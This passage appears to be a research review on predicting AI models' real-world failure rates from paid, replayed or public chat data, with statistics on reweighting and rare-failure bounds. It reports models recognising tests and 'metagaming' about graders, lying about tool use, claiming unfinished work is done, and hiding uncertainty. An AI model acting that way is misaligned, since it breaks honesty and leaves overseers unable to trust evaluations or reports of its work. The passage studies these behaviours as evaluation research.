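No published study seems to have tested paid human conversations in the same way. The closest work, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), describes how the bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer-service agent on simulated customers before real ones. It reports that the simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Nubank still decides what to deploy based on results with live customers.

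Researchers could use PRISM to test how well paid conversations predict failures in real use. They would cut each of its 8,011 conversations at a participant's message, have GPT-5.4 reply, and compare the rates of flagged replies with those in real use. The sample would only be large enough to show the most common behaviours. At GPT-5.4's real rates, 8,011 replies would contain about 26 with invented facts and five with harassment, and most likely none with extremism. OpenAI would also have to run the same graders on these replies, because only it has the real rates. Outsiders could do a weaker version now by giving one model the messages from PRISM and from WildChat and grading both sets of replies in the same way. Because the model and the grader would be the same, any difference would come from what people wrote.

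### Whether the model takes a conversation for a test

Hand-written tests have a further weakness if models recognise them. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure how often GPT-5.2 does this. First, they gave a second copy of GPT-5.2 the whole transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, they used a monitor to check the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. Third, they looked for what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the answer. The June version of their paper gives the rates for each set of conversations.

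| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
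| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector relied largely on format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A high rate in the first column therefore doesn't mean that the model was reasoning about being tested while it worked. On the mathematics problems, the detector identified nearly every test, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning rarely mentioned graders. The rates also don't show how much its answers would have changed if it hadn't noticed any signs of a test.

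Many of the false alarms in real use came from people who were informally testing what the model could do, or who wanted help with school assignments. "False alarm" is a slightly unfair term for the first group's conversations, because these users, like some of BlenderBot's visitors, were testing the model, though nobody had asked them to. A chatbot with many curious users will have organic conversations that look like tests.

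The table doesn't include paid conversations. The detector might classify a crowdworker's request for advice about a coworker as real use because it contains no exam question, or it might flag the request because it is vague. Running the detector on PRISM would be an easy way to find out.

The close match between replayed and real conversations may not last as models improve. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced those original sessions, so part of the gap may exist because Astra is more inclined to wonder whether it is being tested, even in real use. OpenAI considers it a better measure to have a judge try to pick the real session. The judge chose Astra's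 replay 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the earlier replay.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, and Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra's advantage remained about the same. Stated awareness therefore can't explain the difference, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In artificial tests by the company Apollo Research, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, so even an imperfect replay looked much less like a test.

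Some of a model's remarks about testing are unrelated to replays. A reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger such remarks in real sessions as well as simulated ones. Both are common at work.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat, the public logs of a free chatbot service, could be used instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the rate of flagged replies with the rate in real use.

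Estimates from the WildChat conversations had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent conversations. That is a small loss of accuracy given how much else differed. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old, many of the users lived where ChatGPT wasn't available, and all of them knew that strangers might read what they typed. Together, these differences reduced accuracy less than the comparisons of topics and toxic messages might suggest. One reason may be that a model's tendency to invent a fact or overstate its certainty doesn't depend much on who is asking.

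WildChat was less useful for comparing models. For a given behaviour, predictions based on it identified the better of two OpenAI models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An error of about 2.4-fold is small enough to tell whether a behaviour affects 10 or 1,000 replies in 100,000, but two successive models often differ by less than that.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two of the same researchers, extended the test to five models and 19 behaviours. In this test, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did, although WildChat's users had been talking to models that didn't do this. Replaying old messages can evidently expose a new fault, provided they include the kind of request that triggers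 it.

Sheahan and Carroll report that the estimates' errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours they connect with agents as for other behaviours. The six agent-related behaviours include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold in the same post, which covers eight forms of misalignment, including these six. The two averages must have been calculated differently, and a few extreme cases probably dominate the larger one. Larger errors for agent-related behaviours are still plausible, because few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to do tasks such as working through a folder of files. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

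Newer public collections could fill that gap. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses 5,851 coding sessions from one such collection, SWE-chat. The product's developer would have to compare the results with private records, as OpenAI did for WildChat, to find out how well such a collection predicts the product's failures.

Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model was dishonest. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misalignment on WildChat from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it hurt most for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

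### Agreement with Anthropic's artificial tests

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 of its prompts. The grader, GPT-5.4, judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The researchers gave it no list of forbidden behaviours because the companies have different rules about what a model may write.

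They then compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other dangerous behaviour. Eleven models appeared in both sets. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973. This is consistent with one model being two places out of position.

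Such close agreement is surprising, because WildChat's prompts are mostly everyday requests from real people, while Petri's come from a model used to provoke bad behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to dangerous situations. If so, evaluators could learn something about rare disasters from ordinary chats. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, which WildChat also measures. In that case the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour, and Petri's overall score reflects such behaviour less than its designers intended.

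The models' ages may also explain some of the agreement. Newer models behaved better under both methods, and any two tests on which models improve steadily will produce similar rankings, even if they measure different things. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test, but 11 models leave few such pairs. The researchers also took the Petri results from a published chart and used release dates to work out which model some of the points represented. A mistake there would more likely have lowered the agreement than raised it, unless the expected trend influenced their guesses.

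Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that OpenAI's model may have favoured other OpenAI models when it graded them. They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another company would have been more convincing.

The near-perfect agreement with Petri and the 63.9% that WildChat achieved on pairs of OpenAI models measure different things. The 63.9% concerns single behaviours in closely related models, and the researchers checked it against what those models did with real users. The ranking of 11 models covers much larger differences, and they checked it only against another test. Nobody outside the four companies knows how often each model misbehaves in its own product, and the companies can't share the conversations that would show it.

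## Adjusting a paid sample to match real use

A researcher who has only paid conversations can compare their mix of topics with the topic shares that AI companies publish, or with a public log of real conversations, and then reweight the paid conversations to match. This can greatly improve an estimate of how often a model fails in real use, but only under two conditions, and role-play tends to violate one of them.

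### Comparing the mix

The simplest way to measure the difference is to sort both sets of conversations into the same types and compare the shares. In an invented example, a researcher pays for 1,000 conversations. Half of them ask for the model's opinion, 30% ask for information, 20% ask for help with writing, and none are emotional. In real use, the shares are 5%, 50%, 43% and 2%. The total variation distance turns these differences into one number by adding them up, ignoring their signs, and halving the total:

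$$\tfrac{1}{2}(45 + 20 + 23 + 2) = 45 \text{ points}$$

45% of the paid conversations would have to change type for the two mixes to match. Liu and colleagues used this measure of distance to compare the intentions, feedback, emotions and personal details in real and simulated users' messages.

The distance between a paid sample and organic use is hard to interpret without a baseline, because groups of organic users also differ from one another. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares sets of English opening messages from WildChat using MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text overlap, where a score near 1 means they are almost the same. Random samples scored 0.96 on average, messages from different periods 0.54, and messages from different places 0.05. If PRISM scored 0.5 against WildChat, a researcher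 couldn't conclude that payment caused the difference, because organic messages written some months apart can differ as much.

The distance is also a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Seegmiller and Preum tested models trained on one set of messages against models trained on messages like those in the test. The mismatched models lost 44% of the comparisons when the training and test messages came from different periods, and 88% when they came from different groups of users, such as early and late adopters. Yet the user groups' messages overlapped slightly more (0.61) than those from different periods. The loss rate may have been lower across periods partly because the rival models in that test had also trained on earlier months, so they had more in common with the mismatched models.

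### Training a classifier to separate the two sets

Sorting by subject misses differences in how people write. A classifier two-sample test can find differences that nobody thought to look for. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out five steps, which for this purpose would be:

1. Take equal numbers of paid and organic conversations and label each one.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
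3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the conversations set aside.
5. Check whether chance could explain that accuracy.

If the two sets don't differ, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy should be near 50%. With $n$ conversations set aside, the standard error of that accuracy is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 conversations and 5 points for 100. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on papers from a machine learning conference. It detected the difference between subjects every time for all five pairs they compared. When both sets came from the same subject, it wrongly found a difference in 0.2% of trials.

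In the invented example, the most accurate classifier based only on conversation type would label opinion requests as paid and everything else as organic. It would be right 72.5% of the time.

An accuracy near 50% means only that this classifier did not detect a difference with this number of conversations. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if its true accuracy is 53%, a test on 1,000 conversations would detect an accuracy above 50% about 60% of the time, and a test on 100 only 15% of the time.

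The result also depends on the classifier's input. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulated users the same goals as real WildChat users. A language model then described how each user made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. A simple classifier using those descriptions separated real users from simulated ones with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy. But when the researchers measured the distance between the raw conversations, every simulator looked close to real users, because the real and simulated conversations were about the same things.

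A classifier may also have learned the wrong signs. *ConvApparel* (2026) trained one to recognise simulated users that followed written instructions. It recognised only about 4% of conversations from simulated users trained on human examples. A classifier trained on the users that learned from human examples was 97.8% accurate when tested on those that followed written instructions.

Researchers often read too much into a result near 50% when judges try to tell real users from simulated ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people tried to pick the real user from pairs of coding sessions, and picked the simulated one 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). *SWE-Together* concludes that people generally can't distinguish the two, but the interval is also consistent with judges being right 59% of the time. OpenAI's near-even result for replayed coding sessions has a different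 weakness. Williams and colleagues improved the simulation against their judge over eight rounds, so another judge might notice something theirs missed, even though they strengthened theirs in the same rounds.

High accuracy can also be misleading. A classifier could separate PRISM from WildChat almost perfectly only because the model replies in PRISM are about 50 words long. Giving it only the users' opening messages would remove that clue. Researchers can also look at the conversations it classified most confidently to find which feature distinguished them, and then judge whether that feature could affect how often the model fails.

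The conversations used as the organic side of the test also need to come from organic use. *MatrAIx* (2026) proposes using a classifier of this kind to compare simulated users with real logs, and lists PRISM among those logs. PRISM's participants were paid to talk to chatbots, so a simulator that passed the test against PRISM would resemble paid participants.

### Reweighting the invented sample

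To correct the mix, the researcher uses the earlier formula for prevalence, with each type's share of real use, $q(s)$, and its failure rate in the paid sample, $r(s)$:

$$\text{target rate} = \sum_s q(s)\, r(s)$$

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) trace this kind of adjustment back about a century to demographers, who used it to compare populations with different age structures. The table shows this adjustment for the 1,000 paid conversations. Each conversation's weight is its type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the paid sample.

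| Type | Paid conversations | Failures | Real share | Weight | Adds to the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 500 | 40 (8%) | 5% | 0.10 | 0.40 points |
| Information | 300 | 6 (2%) | 50% | 1.67 | 1.00 points |
| Writing | 200 | 2 (1%) | 43% | 2.15 | 0.43 points |
| Emotional | 0 | Unknown | 2% | None | 0 to 2 points |

The model failed in 48 of the 1,000 conversations, so the raw rate is 4.8%. The adjusted rate is between 1.83%, if the model never fails in emotional conversations, and 3.83%, if it always does. Even the higher figure is below the raw rate, so the paid sample overstated the problem, provided that the three measured rates also hold in real use.

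Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on a few conversations. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision. *weightflow* (2026), a guide to survey-weighting software, states it in a form equivalent to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{980^2}{1{,}763} \approx 545$$

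After weighting, the researcher's 1,000 paid conversations give about the same precision as 545 unweighted ones. *balance* (2023), which describes a similar package, notes that this formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Here they are related, because the type with the smallest weight fails most often, so 545 is only a rough guide. Calculating the standard error directly from the three types gives about 0.5 percentage points, or a range of roughly 0.8% to 2.8% around the 1.83% estimate.

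Most of that uncertainty comes from very few failures. The 40 opinion failures add a total of 0.40 points to the estimate, while the other eight add 1.43. One more failure in a writing conversation would raise the estimate by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.01 for one more in an opinion conversation. The estimate would have been more precise if the researcher had paid for fewer opinion conversations and more writing conversations.

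The real shares are uncertain too. If opinion requests made up 10% of real use instead of 5%, and information requests made up 45%, the adjusted rate would be 2.13%. The researcher also has to sort the paid conversations by the same rules the company used.

A classifier can supply weights without sorting conversations into types. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that a classifier's odds, multiplied by a known constant, equal the ratio of the two samples' probabilities. With samples of equal size, a paid conversation with an 80% predicted chance of being organic gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with a 1% chance gets about 0.01. Reweighting works worst when the two sets differ most. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, nearly every paid conversation gets a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few misclassified as organic.

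### The two conditions

Write $p(s)$ for a type's share of the paid sample. The adjusted rate is right, apart from chance, if for every type

$$q(s) > 0 \Rightarrow p(s) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{\text{paid}}(s) = r_{\text{real}}(s)$$

For the adjustment to work, every type of conversation found in real use has to occur in the paid sample, and the model has to fail equally often in paid and organic conversations of the same type. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the corresponding conditions for applying the results of a medical trial to other patients, which they call positivity of selection and conditional exchangeability. They add the assumption that taking part in a study doesn't change a treatment's effect. They also note that most methods correct only for differences between the people, and assume that the setting, the treatment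 and the way of measuring outcomes are the same. The setting is one of the main differences between paid and organic conversations.

The paid sample has no emotional conversations, so it fails the first condition, and weighting can't fix that because any multiple of zero is zero. The gap is easy to see and sometimes cheap to fix. If the researcher paid for 100 emotional conversations, chance error in the failure rate for those conversations would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the standard error of the overall failure rate, because emotional conversations make up only 2% of real use.

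Failures of the second condition are harder to see. Suppose real users' information requests are longer and messier than the paid ones, and the model fails on 5% of them instead of 2%. The true rate for the three measured types is then

$$0.40 + (0.50 \times 5) + 0.43 = 3.33 \text{ points}$$

and the adjusted estimate is still 1.83. Nothing in the paid sample would reveal the error. A classifier that received only the type of each conversation would now find no difference among those three types, because the weights have made their shares match exactly.

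*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) gives the usual names for these two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the mix of types changes but the outcome for each type stays the same. In concept shift, the outcome for a given type changes. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it split its forecast errors between the conversations and the test environment. Reweighting by type corrects only covariate shift, and *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift caused most of the lost performance across many real datasets.

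### Why weighting can't repair role-play

The crowdworker with the invented coworker and the woman with the difficult manager count as the same type. If that type is rarer in the paid sample than in real use, the researcher will give the crowdworker's conversation a weight of, say, 4. This counts the same vague request four times, and the sample still has no request from a user who says that the manager is the problem.

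Pearl and Bareinboim's example of language skills shows why this can go wrong even when the types look sensible. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the results to New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, but they have recorded only language skills, which tend to vary with age. The two cities differ in language skills. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language earlier, the researchers should leave the results alone. If New Yorkers are older, they may need to reweight. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

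The subject of a conversation is an imperfect guide to the user's situation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache at home often has one, while a participant in a medical trial asks because the scenario mentioned it. Giving the headache conversations more weight corrects how often headaches come up, but it doesn't raise the share of those conversations that come from people who have one.

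Narrower types help up to a point. A model responds to the text it receives, along with its settings and any stored memory. If those are identical, a bad reply is equally likely whether or not the user is paid. The second condition fails because a label such as "advice about work" covers very different texts. The researcher could make that condition more plausible by dividing the advice requests by length, or by whether they mention a deadline, and giving more weight to the detailed ones. But dividing 200 writing conversations into 40 types leaves an average of five in each, and some types will be empty, which makes the first condition less plausible.

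Weighting needs particular care when the types of conversation depend on what the model says. For example, users have less reason to object to a model that agrees with them, so the share who push back will change with the model. That makes pushback a problematic variable to weight by, even though it is relevant to sycophancy (Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back). Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula fails when the treatment, in this case the model, affects the variable used for weighting. Types based on the opening message avoid this problem because the user writes that message before the model replies.

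Weights based on the text of conversations can't make a paid sample match real use when the outcome is something the user does. A participant given a script about a headache and a patient with a real one could receive the same advice to go to hospital, but only the patient would have to decide whether to go.

Comparing two models requires a weaker assumption. Degtiar and Rose note that when estimating a difference between treatments, only the average difference within each type has to be the same in both populations. Even this condition can fail, as it did when the performance of Cambridge's bus system dropped far more than that of its rivals with real callers.

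The only direct check on the second condition is to grade some organic conversations of the same type. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly notes that researchers can compare outcomes only for cases that occur in both samples, and may otherwise have to collect new data. In the invented example, 200 donated information requests should contain about four failures if the 2% failure rate from the paid sample holds, and about ten if the real rate is 5%. Chance could still hide that difference, but the check would be much more informative than refining the weights.

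No published study seems to have reweighted paid conversations to match organic ones. The closest recent work corrects for other differences. *OTROPE* (2026) reweights replies that people have already rated so that they resemble a new model's replies, which avoids collecting new ratings. It also shows that an established method for this can be biased and very imprecise in finite samples. Sheahan and Carroll don't describe reweighting WildChat to match current ChatGPT use. Reweighting might have improved some of their estimates, but it couldn't have added the agent tasks that WildChat mostly lacks.

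### When a sample contains no failures

A paid study often finds no failures of a certain kind at all. If the true rate is $p$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if none of the 8,011 PRISM conversations contained a certain failure, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/8,011, or about one conversation in 2,700. A failure at that rate would still affect a large number of conversations in a service with hundreds of millions of users. GPT-5.4's bad replies about non-violent crime, which occur at a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 in real use, would be missing from a random sample of 8,011 about 40% of the time.

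The limit applies only to conversations like those in the sample, so the rate could be above 0.04% in WildChat or ChatGPT, where people ask for different things. Even for conversations like PRISM's, the limit may be too low, because each participant had about six conversations. If a failure depended entirely on who was asking, the calculation should use the number of participants, 1,396, and the limit would rise to about 0.2%.

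Reweighting raises the limit as well. If the invented sample of 1,000 had contained no failures, the unweighted limit would be 0.3%. But the 200 writing conversations can rule out only failure rates above 1.5% for that type. Writing makes up 43% of real use, so its failures could easily have added about 0.65% to the overall rate without appearing in the sample. The emotional conversations could still add up to 2 percentage points.

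Larger samples make rare failures easier to detect, but progress is slow. Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure has to occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. To get the limit down to 0.001%, a researcher would need 300,000 conversations without a failure, which would cost around £550,000 at the rate PRISM paid its participants. Even OpenAI can't reliably find the rarest failures by using larger samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

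They suggest that future replays could deliberately include more of the conversations likely to go wrong, and then correct for the oversampling. Researchers who pay for conversations can do the same by deciding in advance how many of each type to commission. In the invented example, they could pay for 1,000 emotional conversations and then weight them as 2% of the total. If none failed, they could estimate that the failure rate for that type is below 0.3% and that it adds less than 0.006 percentage points to the overall rate. This assumes that people paid to sound distressed write the way distressed people do.
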